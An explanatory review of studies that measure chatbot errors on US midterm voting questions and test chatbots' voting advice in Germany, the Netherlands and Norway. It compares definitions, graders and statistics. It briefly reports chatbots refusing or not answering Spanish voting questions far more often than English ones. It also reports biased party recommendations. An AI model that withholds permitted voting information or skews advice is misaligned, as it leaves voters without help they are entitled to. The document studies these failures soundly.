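States United's *AI and Elections* reports the lowest error rate. The nonprofit tested AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results, and the free version of ChatGPT with plain questions, such as how to register to vote. In late 2025 it found errors in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In early 2026 it found none in 402 answers.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports the highest figure, a 90% chance that an answer about the midterms has a material flaw. Its news benchmark covers politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health care and other topics. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

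The other three tests fall in between. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examined 2,400 answers, half in English and half in Spanish, about ten states. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) announced interim results from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, whose contractor had by then collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) tested six chatbots for The Washington Post.

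| Study | Questions | Systems | Dates | Grading | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | Three basic questions, six states | ChatGPT, Google AI Overviews | September–October 2025 | Researchers, against state election websites | Errors in 6.9% of 216 Google answers and 8.2% of 281 ChatGPT answers |
| States United, second round | Ten standard questions, three states | The same two | January–February 2026 | As before | Errors in 0% of 402 answers |
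| Forum AI | 3,136 prompts on the news | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | Several months to May 2026 | AI judges tuned to match experts | 90% of election answers failed at least one of three criteria |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | 15 ordinary and 5 leading questions for each of ten states | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Muse Spark | June 2026 | Seven analysts with a prepared answer key, after a language model's first pass | 29% of 900 English answers to ordinary questions were incomplete, outdated or wrong |
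| Gardner | Google autocomplete searches, word for word | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, two Google search products | October 2026 for the graded sample | Full method promised for November | 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong |
| Schaul and Duncan | A voter guide for an address in every county | Six chatbots | Published October 2026 | Newspaper's own analysis | 22% of guides that named a congressional district named the wrong one |

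### What counted as a failure

If an Ohio voter had asked when a mailed ballot has to arrive and a chatbot had replied "by Election Day", States United would have passed the answer because it is true. De la Fuente and colleagues would probably have marked it incomplete, because a voter who trusted it could miss the 7:30 p.m. deadline. Forum AI would have passed it for accuracy but failed it overall if the chatbot had also cited a Chinese state newspaper.

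States United counted an answer as inaccurate only if it contained a false claim. ChatGPT therefore made no errors by this rule in early 2026, even though 88.9% of its answers about candidates for governor gave incomplete lists. The published percentages fit 16 incomplete lists out of 18. The results were worst for Arizona, which had at least nine declared candidates and filing still open. Neither ChatGPT nor Google produced a complete list for that state. A voter choosing among candidates would surely consider an answer wrong if it left out three of them.

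States United cared most about whether an answer sent voters to their state's election website. ChatGPT mentioned the site in 39.4% of its answers, and Google's written summaries did so in 55.6%. Both mentioned it much more often when asked for the nearest polling place, which neither could work out without an address. This measure is useful, but a chatbot could score higher by mentioning the site more often, even if its answers became no more accurate.

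Forum AI failed an answer for any of three flaws: a factual error, a clear partisan lean, or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Combining criteria in this way pushes the total up quickly. Suppose that 36% of answers fail on accuracy, 60% on neutrality and 60% on sources, where both 60% figures are invented, and that the three kinds of failure are independent. The share of answers that pass everything is then

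0.64 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.1024

so about 90% fail at least once, although no single criterion fails more than 60%.

Real failures are probably not independent, but the two published figures support one conclusion either way. If 90% of the election answers failed on something and 36% had a factual error, the remaining 54% failed only for their slant or their sources. Such failures must have been far more common on elections than on other topics. Across the whole benchmark, just under a quarter of answers failed on neutrality and about 15% cited a state-controlled outlet, which adds up to less than 40% even with no overlap. Some election prompts were also hard to answer neutrally, such as a pair in which one asserted that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it.

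The third criterion is somewhat unclear. Bloomberg Law quotes the study as counting failures of "source selection", which sounds broader than citing state-controlled media. The difference could be large if the criterion also covers commercial sources, such as retailers or consulting firms, because more than 45% of all answers cited one. Under either definition, the 90% figure is a poor guide to how often chatbots give voters the wrong deadline.

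De la Fuente and colleagues found that 29% of English answers to ordinary questions were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, but say that only the 12% that were outdated or inaccurate could seriously mislead voters. This seems inconsistent with their scoring rules, under which an answer is "incomplete" only if it could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a wasted trip. By that definition, all 29% could lead someone to lose their vote. In practice, the analysts seem to have applied "incomplete" to omissions that varied widely in seriousness, including some that were merely unhelpful.

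Gardner separates these questions more clearly. In the October sample, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a step. The first measure is similar to one used by de la Fuente and colleagues, who found 12% of answers outdated or inaccurate. The two teams got similar results even though they asked the chatbots different questions and tested only some of the same chatbots.

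The choice of denominator can affect an error rate as much as the choice of concept. Schaul and Duncan found that 48% of the voter guides named no congressional district, and that 22% of the rest named the wrong one. Out of 100 guides, that makes 48 with no district, about 11 with the wrong district and about 41 with the right one. The error rate is 11% if naming no district is acceptable, 22% among guides that named a district, and 59% if every guide must name the right one. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, described the same results as "a nearly 48-percent error rate", which counts missing answers as false ones.

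### No errors in 402 answers

A run of 402 answers without an error does not prove an error rate of zero. If the true rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no error in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before that chance drops below 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 402 answers, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 402, or about 0.75%. This would be an excellent result, but the calculation isn't valid here because some answers contained no claim to check and the answers were not independent.

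On or around 2 February 2026, partway through the test, Google began answering election questions with a bare list of links. The earlier summaries had averaged 224.5 words, and the new format contained nine. States United had planned to compare a private browser session with a Google account that had a history of visiting sites sceptical of election results, but all 79 answers from that account were lists of links, as were many from the private session. These lists contain no deadline or date that could be wrong, yet they were still counted among the 402 answers. Without the 79, the limit rises to 3 ÷ 323, or about 0.93%, and it would rise further without the other lists.

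Whether the answers are independent makes a bigger difference. The published questions produce at most 34 distinct prompts: eleven for each of three states, counting the question about candidates once for each of three offices, and one about swing states. The researchers asked each prompt many times, and a chatbot that finds the right page once will probably find it again. In the extreme case, where all answers to the same prompt are right or wrong together, the test contains only 34 independent observations, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 8%. The true rate is probably well below that, but 8% is about as high as the error rates from 2025.

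ChatGPT and Google probably improved on these questions. At the old error rates, about 30 errors would be expected in 402 independent answers. However, the comparison is imperfect because the second round covered three states instead of six and added several new questions. The limit also applies only to questions like the ones asked. Gardner reports that in October, ChatGPT was outdated or wrong on one voting question in ten.

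The change of format also meant that the researchers could no longer reliably compare the two kinds of browsing, because they couldn't separate the effect of the account from the effect of the date. Google may have been adjusting the format during the study, since summaries returned on a few days in February and then disappeared again. Spot checks suggested that questions on other subjects still got summaries. After the change, voters got an average of 9.6 links instead of 3.7, with no text to help them choose among them.

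States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed. It replied that Google wanted to reduce false statements, improve relations with publishers and increase revenue. The conclusion of the States United report mistakenly treats the revenue aim as Google's own account. A language model can write a plausible explanation of a business decision without knowing how its developer made it.

### The same chatbots in different tests

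The studies tested different mixes of chatbots, which accounts for much of the remaining gap between their results. Three of the studies report results for individual chatbots, and these results agree more closely than the overall averages do.

| Chatbot | Forum AI: any factual error, all news topics | De la Fuente and colleagues: not fully accurate, ordinary questions in English | Gardner: outdated or wrong, voting questions |
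|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | 11% | 1 in 10 |
| Gemini | 25% | 16% | Not given |
| Claude | 41% | 36% | 1 in 3 |
| Grok | 43% | 34% | Not tested |

Some of these numbers match closely partly by coincidence, because the columns count different things. The order of the chatbots is more convincing, because ChatGPT did best in the first two tests and Claude did far worse than ChatGPT in all three. A valid test should show this kind of agreement between separate measures. Claude did badly even though Forum AI gave it the highest average score for source quality.

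A study's average therefore depends heavily on which products it includes. The October sample in Gardner had an overall error rate of 13.9% for voting answers, with rates of roughly 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT. If the sample held the same number of voting answers from each of the seven products, the other four averaged about 7%. Without Claude and Copilot, the overall rate would then fall to about 8%, much the same as States United found in 2025 for ChatGPT and Google alone. The announcement gives the size of the whole collection but not of the graded sample, so a margin of error cannot be calculated for any of these rates.

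An average that counts every chatbot equally also doesn't account for how many voters use each one. One Pew Research Center survey that States United cites found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, far more than use any other chatbot. An average weighted by use would count ChatGPT more heavily and look better.

Schaul and Duncan offer a partial check on the ranking. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ gave the wrong congressional district most often, for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode were wrong least often, mainly because they usually gave no district. Each chatbot seems to have been tested on a different set of addresses, which weakens the comparison a little. The 3,000-odd guides amount to about one per county, as the country has a little over 3,100 counties.

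### Easy questions and hard ones

De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately picked states with new laws, lawsuits or past controversies, and based eight of the fifteen ordinary questions for each state on that state's own rules. They warn that their results apply to these harder conditions and not to the whole country. The answers for Ohio were among the worst, with 52% fully accurate and 28% outdated or wrong, compared with 7% outdated or wrong for Georgia.

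Many of the errors concerned rules that had recently changed. In Arizona, if officials cannot match a voter's signature to the one on file, the voter has five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days. For Pennsylvania, all six models warned in at least one language that a missing or incorrect date on the outer envelope could by itself invalidate a ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. For Minnesota, models often wrote that the witness to an absentee ballot must be a registered voter in the state or a notary, a rule the legislature had relaxed in 2024.

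Even the best model scored only 70% in Arizona, which suggests a shortage of clear, current web pages there. In Ohio and North Carolina, the models' scores varied widely, from 30% to 83% in Ohio, so the information was available but some models failed to use it properly. Election offices could help with the shortage of clear pages by removing old ones, but developers need to fix how the models use available information.

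The models were also more likely to leave out a relevant fact when the question was broad. Utah asks voters to write four digits of an identification number on a mail ballot, but in 2026 officials can still check the signature if the digits are missing. When asked directly about this rule, the models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. Of their 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those nine explained the signature check. A test made up of direct questions would have made the models look much better than a test made up of the broad questions that many voters are likely to ask.

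Gardner took the wording of questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which are a good record of what people type into a search box but a less certain guide to what they ask a chatbot, where they can explain their situation and ask follow-up questions. The questions went well beyond voting rules, covering candidates' backgrounds, controversies and likely winners. Overall, 5.1% of answers had at least one clear factual error, and 10.9% had a clear error or a misleading claim. The rates may be lower because chatbots answer questions about candidates more accurately than questions about voting rules, or only because "clear error" was a stricter standard than "outdated or inaccurate".

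Voters who use chatbots ask more about candidates than about procedures. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of people who used chatbots for this purpose looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked claims they had heard elsewhere, while only 40% asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. An evaluator who wanted a single error rate for election questions would have to weight the topics by something like these shares, which none of the headline figures does.

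### Graders that imitate experts

People cannot easily grade 12,542 answers, so Forum AI used AI models as graders. It first asked a bipartisan group of experts, including former officials, economists and journalists, to define good answers. It then adjusted the graders repeatedly until their judgments matched the experts' consensus 86% of the time.

Agreement of 86% still leaves plenty of room for error. If the judges and the experts each failed 30% of answers, they would agree on 58% by chance, and 86% agreement would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.67. Repeated adjustment can also overstate how well the judges agree with experts on new answers, because the judges may fit the particular examples used to tune them. Measuring agreement on expert judgements not used in the tuning guards against this.

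A judge that wrongly failed 14% of good answers would report an error rate of at least 14% even for a perfect chatbot. The accuracy judge reported an error rate of 9% for ChatGPT, so it must wrongly fail fewer good answers than that. It could still miss errors, or penalize some chatbots' style more than others'. Longer answers also contain more claims, so a chatbot that writes at length will tend to fail more often under a rule that fails an answer for one false detail. Some of the mistakes that Forum AI lists, such as a share price off by a few dollars, are much less serious than a wrong election date.

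For their ordinary questions, de la Fuente and colleagues used a language model only to flag possible problems, which analysts then judged against an answer key. This is slower, but it lets other people dispute the scores rule by rule. For the leading questions, they had a model do the coding, checked 5% of its decisions by hand, and found 92% to 100% of those correct.

### The product and the date

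*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* tested five of its six models through an API, the interface companies provide for software developers. De la Fuente and colleagues turned on web search and set each query's location to the right state, but the API may lack the consumer app's system prompts and election safeguards. They had to question Meta's chatbot by hand, so its results are not strictly comparable with the rest.

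Companies have objected to API tests before. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* describes how, in January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects gathered more than 40 election officials and other experts to rate answers from five models. Half of the 130 answers were inaccurate, according to most of their raters. A Meta spokesperson called the results "meaningless" because the public used a different product, and Google made a similar complaint. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the error rate is now only of historical interest, but the objection is still partly valid. For example, Claude's app shows a banner that sends people with election questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service, and a grader who reads only the model's text misses it. However, the banner does not correct a false deadline in the answer.

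States United avoided this problem by using the free consumer products, but its results depended on when it asked its questions. In early 2026, around when the researchers were asking chatbots for the date of Arizona's primary, the state moved it from 4 August to 21 July, so the same answer could be right one week and wrong the next. Studies that ran months apart also tested different versions of the chatbots.

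De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once per model and language. One run per question is enough to estimate an average over 900 answers, but not to determine whether a model reliably states a particular rule correctly. The same model sometimes got a point right in one answer and wrong in another.

### English and Spanish

All six models did worse in Spanish than in English. On ordinary questions, de la Fuente and colleagues rated 71% of English answers and 55% of Spanish ones fully accurate. GPT-5.5 fell the least, from 89% to 82%. Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38% and DeepSeek from 64% to 40%.

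Spanish answers were worse than English ones mostly because they left out information. About 12% of English answers and 18% of Spanish answers were outdated or wrong, which accounts for only about a third of the gap. More often, a Spanish answer had the main point right but lacked a deadline, an exception or a document that the voter would need. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so length does not explain the omissions. Literal translation caused some of the problems, for instance by blurring the difference between a polling place and a county election office. The simple question "¿Puedo votar por correo?" ("Can I vote by mail?") received a complete answer 42% of the time, compared with 77% for the English version.

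As a sensible precaution against uneven marking, the analysts compared the English and Spanish answers side by side for the 25 questions on which the scores differed most. If anything, this would tend to make the measured gap too small, because it corrects marking errors that exaggerated the difference but not those that concealed it.

The gap between English and Spanish answers almost disappeared on the leading questions, which contained false or misleading claims about topics such as voting machines and noncitizen voting. The models rejected the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and supported it in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute the high rejection rates to extensive news coverage and fact-checking of past fraud claims. A language gap measured on false claims would therefore be a poor guide to the gap on postal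 deadlines, though both topics count as "election information".

From September, the Gardner project asked chatbots Spanish versions of four questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The chatbots refused, returned an error message or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An evaluator who graded only the answers received would miss this difference.

Both studies point to sources as part of the cause. According to Gardner, only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. In the data of de la Fuente and colleagues, only a third of the answers that cited no source were complete, and among such answers in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. The models had probably not searched the web for these answers. When chatbots did cite sources, the type of source mattered little. Government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations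 and only 38% of Gemini's, yet these were the two most accurate models.

### What the companies replied

McQue's story for NPR combined the October results from Innovating for the Public Good with NPR's own test of five chatbots, four of which listed candidates to vote for. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, while Microsoft and Meta answered in general terms.

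Both companies had also replied to Schaul and Duncan. Anthropic mentioned its efforts to test and safeguard its models and a new partnership with the nonprofit Democracy Works to bring official voting information into conversations with Claude. OpenAI, which also has a partnership with Democracy Works, said that it fixes problems when it learns of them and that ChatGPT shows its sources so that people can judge them.

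The partnerships are a fair reason to discount older results, and de la Fuente and colleagues accept that their June data may not fully reflect them. But the partnerships do not explain the errors that the Post and Innovating for the Public Good reported in October. Visible sources help only readers who check them and can judge their quality. ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district for an address in Burke County, Georgia, repeating an error from a largely AI-generated website. The site's owner told Schaul and Duncan, "I'm just a guy with a laptop", and corrected the page.

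OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots handle requests for voter guides after the newspaper contacted them, and Amazon said it had paused the feature. The changes helped voters, but anyone who repeats the test will not be testing the same systems.

### How many voters ask

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people from 12 to 18 October. It found that 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about the election. Of those users, 40% asked about registration, polling places or mail voting, so about 3% of all adults, or several million people, asked a chatbot about how to vote.

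Survey figures on use vary almost as much as the error rates do. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. That figure covers any past use, not just use for this year's election, and "AI" includes more than chatbots. Some people also see AI answers without asking for them. About 60% of adults say they read the AI summaries above search results, according to Pew figures in States United's report, and someone who googles "Ohio ballot deadline" and reads the summary may not consider that using a chatbot.

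## Voting advice from chatbots

Some voters ask a chatbot which party to vote for. Evaluators can check an answer about a ballot deadline against the law, but they have no equivalent standard for which party suits a voter. The closest they have is the results of voting advice applications, websites that ask people for their views on a set of political statements and show which parties agree with them most.

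### Matching a voter to parties

Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education runs the Wahl-O-Mat, which had 38 statements for the federal election of February 2025. One was that Germany should continue to support Ukraine militarily. Each party answers "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" and can give its reasons. Users then respond to the same statements, and the site ranks the parties by how closely their answers match. The Dutch StemWijzer, on which the Wahl-O-Mat was based, works similarly, with 30 statements.

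The usual method of matching measures the distance between voter and party on each issue and gives more weight to issues the voter cares about. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, write it roughly as follows:

closeness to a party = −(w₁ × |x₁ − z₁| + w₂ × |x₂ − z₂| + …)

Here x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position and w is the issue's importance to the voter. Perfect agreement scores zero, and every disagreement lowers the score. The table shows an invented voter and two invented parties, with positions from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5.

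| Issue | Voter | Importance | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and services | 8 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Immigration | 6 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Climate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

With the weights, party A scores −(3×1 + 5×2 + 2×1) = −15 and party B scores −(3×3 + 5×0 + 2×2) = −13, so the advice is B. Without the weights, A is 4 points from the voter and B is 5, so the advice would be A. Both rules are reasonable, so a recommendation can be wrong only relative to a stated rule.

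The parties' published positions are a firmer standard than any rule for matching voters to parties. A chatbot that says the Greens oppose a measure the party has said it supports is wrong under every such rule. An evaluator can therefore test separately whether a chatbot reports positions correctly and whether it recommends a sensible party.

### Reporting what a party thinks

When a chatbot with web search gets a party's position wrong, an evaluator cannot easily tell whether the search found a bad page or the model misread a good one. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) therefore tested models without web search. They took the reasons parties gave for their positions on statements in the Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer for the 2025 elections, and had a language model rewrite each one as a passage of four to six sentences. They then gave the passage to the model under test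 and asked for the party's position on the statement. The benchmark has 485 items, 245 from seven German parties and 240 from eight Dutch ones. In May and June 2026, they used it to test GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash.

Earlier tests of this kind mostly checked whether the model got the party's stance right. Peters and colleagues also scored whether the response added unsupported claims, whether it praised, criticized or softened the party's view, and whether its confidence matched the evidence. Three other language models answered yes-or-no questions about each response, and the majority answer determined each result.

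They then changed the evidence in five ways. The table gives the average scores for Germany.

| Evidence given to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| The party's position, clearly stated | 97% |
| The same passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | Within 1 point of 97% |
| The position of a party at the other end of the spectrum, under this party's name | Within 1 point of 97% |
| Nothing | 86% |
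| The passage rewritten to hide the party's stance | 85% |
| The passage plus another that conflicts with it | 80% |

The models did well when the evidence gave a definite answer and worse when it did not. For example, one rewritten passage says that peace in Europe is a top priority for the centre-right CDU/CSU, but not whether the party would send weapons to Ukraine. A good answer would point out this gap. Given such passages, the models made the limits of the evidence clear only 61% of the time, and about a quarter of their answers contained unsupported claims.

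In the German test, GPT and Qwen often adopted the first of two conflicting passages. That passage tended to match the party's real position, so the models may have favoured it because it came first or because it fitted what they had learned in training. Reversing the order would help to separate these explanations. The preference did not appear in the Dutch test, which counts against a general preference for the first passage.

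When given no evidence, GPT always declined to state a party's position. Claude and Qwen almost always said that the evidence was missing, but often went on to answer from memory. These answers matched the party's real stance 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. Peters and colleagues count them as failures, although some voters would surely prefer a clearly labelled answer that is usually right. The case for declining is stronger before an election than these figures suggest, because the researchers ran the test months after both elections, on models whose training data ended close to the election dates. A voter during a campaign may ask about a position that a party adopted last week, which the training data would not include.

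The high score for swapped positions is also only partly reassuring, because models passed by reporting what the passage said even though the party actually held a different position. This is right when the source is sound, but a chatbot that does this will also repeat errors from a bad web page, as ChatGPT did with the wrong congressional district in Georgia.

#### Differences by party and language

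Scores for every German party were between 94% and 99% when the evidence was clear, but they differed more between parties when it was missing or unclear. With no evidence, Qwen scored 28 points lower on the far-left party Die Linke than on the other parties, largely because it answered from memory more often. Qwen showed the same pattern in the Dutch test for the left-wing SP and the far-right PVV. For the newer parties BSW in Germany and BBB in the Netherlands, models tended to merge conflicting passages into one position without mentioning the conflict.

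Models also softened the language of some parties more than others. The far-right AfD had the most unusual scores on this measure, and its scores improved most when Peters and colleagues replaced party names with labels such as "Party A". The passages were otherwise the same, so the name must have made a difference. The differences in softening became much smaller when the models were asked to answer in English about German evidence. In the Dutch test, a weaker version of the German softening pattern appeared only when the models answered in English. Overall, the Dutch scores were higher and the gaps between parties smaller, but the models ranked in the same order and the same conditions were difficult for them.

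The softening results need caution because the rewriting had made the parties sound more forceful. Words such as "extreme" and "absolutely" were more than twice as common in the rewritten passages as in the originals, so a model that toned down a passage might have brought it closer to what the party wrote. Peters and colleagues found almost no link between how much the rewriting had lengthened a passage and how often models softened it, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. One of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash, had also rewritten the passages. The judges disagreed more about softening than about other forms of bias, and no human graders checked their decisions.

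When the evidence is supplied, these failures can be attributed to the models, but the test then leaves out the search, where most of the errors arose in the February test of chatbots on BBC news. So a score of 97% with the right passage supplied is closer to an upper limit on a chatbot's accuracy than to an estimate of it.

### Recommending a party

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested chatbots' voting recommendations before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. It gave 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat, and asked them for voting advice (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025, *Fact check*). It compared the results with those of StemWijzer and a similar site, Kieskompas.

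The chatbots put either the PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of their recommendations. One chatbot did so more than 80% of the time, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reported that the PVV took 30% of first places and GroenLinks-PvdA 25%. The chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats (CDA), BBB, SGP or DENK first, even for profiles that matched those parties' views exactly.

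The 56% measures how concentrated the advice was, and an error rate would have been more useful. Firstpost reported that the profiles represented the parties evenly, which makes it possible to estimate a rough minimum error rate. With fifteen parties, for instance, a perfect adviser would recommend any given pair for 2 ÷ 15, or about 13%, of the profiles. If the chatbots recommended the pair for 56%, at least about 43% of their recommendations were wrong, assuming that each profile had one best match. The true figure would be higher if they also confused the two parties with each other or made mistakes in recommending the others.

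This is strong evidence of a fault, because a profile that matches one party exactly should be easy to match. It is weaker evidence about real voters, who are not spread evenly across parties. The two favoured parties were forecast to win the most seats, so the chatbots would probably give wrong advice less often to a sample that resembled the electorate. People's descriptions of their views are also less neat than the profiles, and some people ignore the advice. The test did not measure how many people changed their vote.

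The project also did not establish a cause. Joost van der Burgt, who managed it, suggested that a language model picks a party that seems a safe choice for the voter's side of the political spectrum. That explanation fits the two big parties but not JA21, a fairly new right-wing party with less media coverage, which the chatbots recommended surprisingly often.

Atkinson and Saproza found a similar pattern using the views of real German voters. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the answers of 6,022 people who voted in the 2025 federal election and were surveyed afterwards. The answers covered taxes and public services, immigration, and climate policy, and respondents rated how important each issue was. Atkinson and Saproza compared Gemini's choices with the results of the formula above, using party positions from a survey of political scientists.

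Gemini chose the same party as the formula for 68% of the voters. It recommended the AfD to 29% of them, about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and Die Linke to under 2%, compared with the formula's 5%. Most of the mismatches were between parties on the same side of politics. The extra AfD recommendations went mainly to people whom the formula matched with the CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and Gemini recommended the centre-left SPD to most of the voters whom only the formula matched with Die Linke. A user who knows only that they are on the left can therefore find a chatbot's advice sensible even when it names the wrong party.

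Atkinson and Saproza also report that Gemini's advice would have moved just over half of the voters to a party closer to their views, and about 12% to one further away. The gains were largest among people with little education or interest in politics. This is encouraging, but it partly reflects the method. The people in the survey had chosen a party for many reasons, whereas Gemini's advice and the scoring rule were based on the same three issues. Someone who voted for Die Linke because of its policy on rents would count as having made a poor choice. The study also gave Gemini the voters' views as numbers, in files of 20 people each, rather than through conversation.

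Both studies show that a chatbot can give good-sounding advice in which smaller parties hardly appear. Neither shows that chatbots favour the far right in general, and the Dutch chatbots recommended GroenLinks-PvdA almost as often as the PVV. Danish researchers also found that chatbots tend to favour certain parties, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). Favouring parties in voting advice is distinct from a model's own political slant, which evaluators measure by other means.

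### A voter guide that users trusted

A developer can try to avoid these problems by building a system only for elections. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes one such guide, which used data from the nonpartisan website Ballotpedia. In 2024 the team tested it in a preregistered experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Some participants used the guide, and others used whatever source of election information they preferred.

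Participants who used the guide rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with the other group, they also reported being more likely to vote, feeling less hostile to the opposing party, and having chosen candidates closer to their own policy preferences.

The ratings show that people liked the guide, but users cannot easily judge its accuracy. Someone who knows nothing about the candidates for a school board cannot tell whether the guide has mixed up two of them. Bias is equally hard to notice from a single conversation, since a guide could describe one party's candidates more warmly and still seem fair to each user. An independent check would compare a sample of answers with Ballotpedia's pages, and a sample of those pages with the candidates' own statements. The published summary does not include results from such a check.

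The comparison between the groups is better evidence, because both groups answered the same questions. But people who say they intend to vote may not do so, and election records could show who did. The team plans an audit to compare a related tool, VoteMate, with leading general models on accuracy, neutrality and which questions they answer. The audit should provide most of the evidence that the ratings lack.

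### Why Norwegian newsrooms dropped their chatbots

In January 2025, three of Norway's largest news organizations, the broadcaster TV2 and the newspapers VG and Dagbladet, expected to offer readers a chatbot for that September's parliamentary election. They thought it could replace their party selection quizzes, which work much like the Wahl-O-Mat. In *The GenAI Catch-22*, Reisjå and Løvlie (2026) followed these three and the public broadcaster NRK through 13 interviews over ten months. NRK did not allow AI services for the public but explored using AI to let people customize its quiz. By the end of the summer, all four had given up on AI-powered quizzes.

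Their first reason was accuracy. VG and TV2 had run popular chatbots during the 2024 US election. VG's answered about 100,000 questions and TV2's about 70,000. Questions about Norwegian politics turned out to be harder to answer. VG's manager said this was because 22 parties were standing and readers asked more detailed questions about their own country. Success with the US election was therefore a poor guide to how well a chatbot would handle the Norwegian one, even for the same newsroom and audience.

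The second reason was that readers showed little interest. In NRK's tests, people preferred choosing from a list to describing their interests in their own words. The ordinary quizzes remained popular. Users completed NRK's quiz 2.9 million times in an election with 3.2 million votes.

The managers described these tests in interviews but gave no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how inaccurate the chatbots were. The managers' decisions are still informative because they had been enthusiastic about AI and expected competitors to launch election chatbots.

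Journalists at several of the newsrooms used AI to search party programmes and summarize positions for their quizzes. At TV2, a student intern did this work. She said that four or five errors got into the quiz because she had not checked everything properly. One question also included "working capital", a phrase that opponents of Norway's wealth tax use as an argument, but an economics journalist spotted it before publication. NRK's more experienced quiz maker stopped using the AI tool because correcting its mistakes took longer than doing the work himself.

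Using chatbots to build voting quizzes could weaken the answer key that evaluators rely on. At Dagbladet, a journalist used ChatGPT and Claude to help place parties on a scale, and checked the facts where the two disagreed. But two models can easily make the same mistake, especially about a small party. If an evaluator then tests a chatbot against the quiz, a shared error will count as a correct answer. The Wahl-O-Mat has an advantage here because it uses the parties' own answers.

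### Are restricted systems easier to validate?

The usual argument for a restricted system is that evaluators know what it should contain. With seven parties and 38 statements, a small team could check all 266 positions. Nobody can check ChatGPT's answers to every political question people might ask.

Developers can restrict a chatbot's purpose, sources or answers, with different effects. Restricting the purpose alone achieves little. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, local media reported that AI voting aids had recommended parties that were not standing. One of the sites, keus.nl, ran on Claude, and its maker took it offline before the interior minister answered parliamentary questions on the subject. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)* (2026), the minister replied that such systems draw on patterns in training data instead of validated local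 information, and stay unreliable even under very strict instructions. He gave no error rate.

Restricting the sources helps more. The German chatbot wahl.chat relies on party manifestos, so evaluators can check its answers against them. It attributes claims to the party and is meant to tell the user when a party has not addressed a point. The results of Peters and colleagues suggest that wahl.chat should do well where a manifesto is clear, and that evaluators should concentrate on points the manifesto leaves vague or does not address. The chatbot's creator, Michel Schimpf, accepts that a determined user can still push it towards biased answers.

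A chatbot is easiest to validate when its answers are restricted. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped develop a chatbot that explains terms in Dutch voting aids with replies that researchers wrote in advance. Reviewers can read every reply before launch, but they still need to test whether the chatbot picks the right reply for the question and whether voters understand it.

Each restriction reduces what the system can cover. The BSW gave no reasons for 21 of the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements in 2025, so a chatbot that relied only on parties' stated reasons could not explain the BSW's positions on those 21. A fixed list of statements also leaves out issues that arise late in a campaign, and its authors decide which topics matter. General chatbots let voters start with their own concerns. They may also reach people who would never visit a voting aid. Users of voting aids tend to be young,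 educated and already interested in politics.

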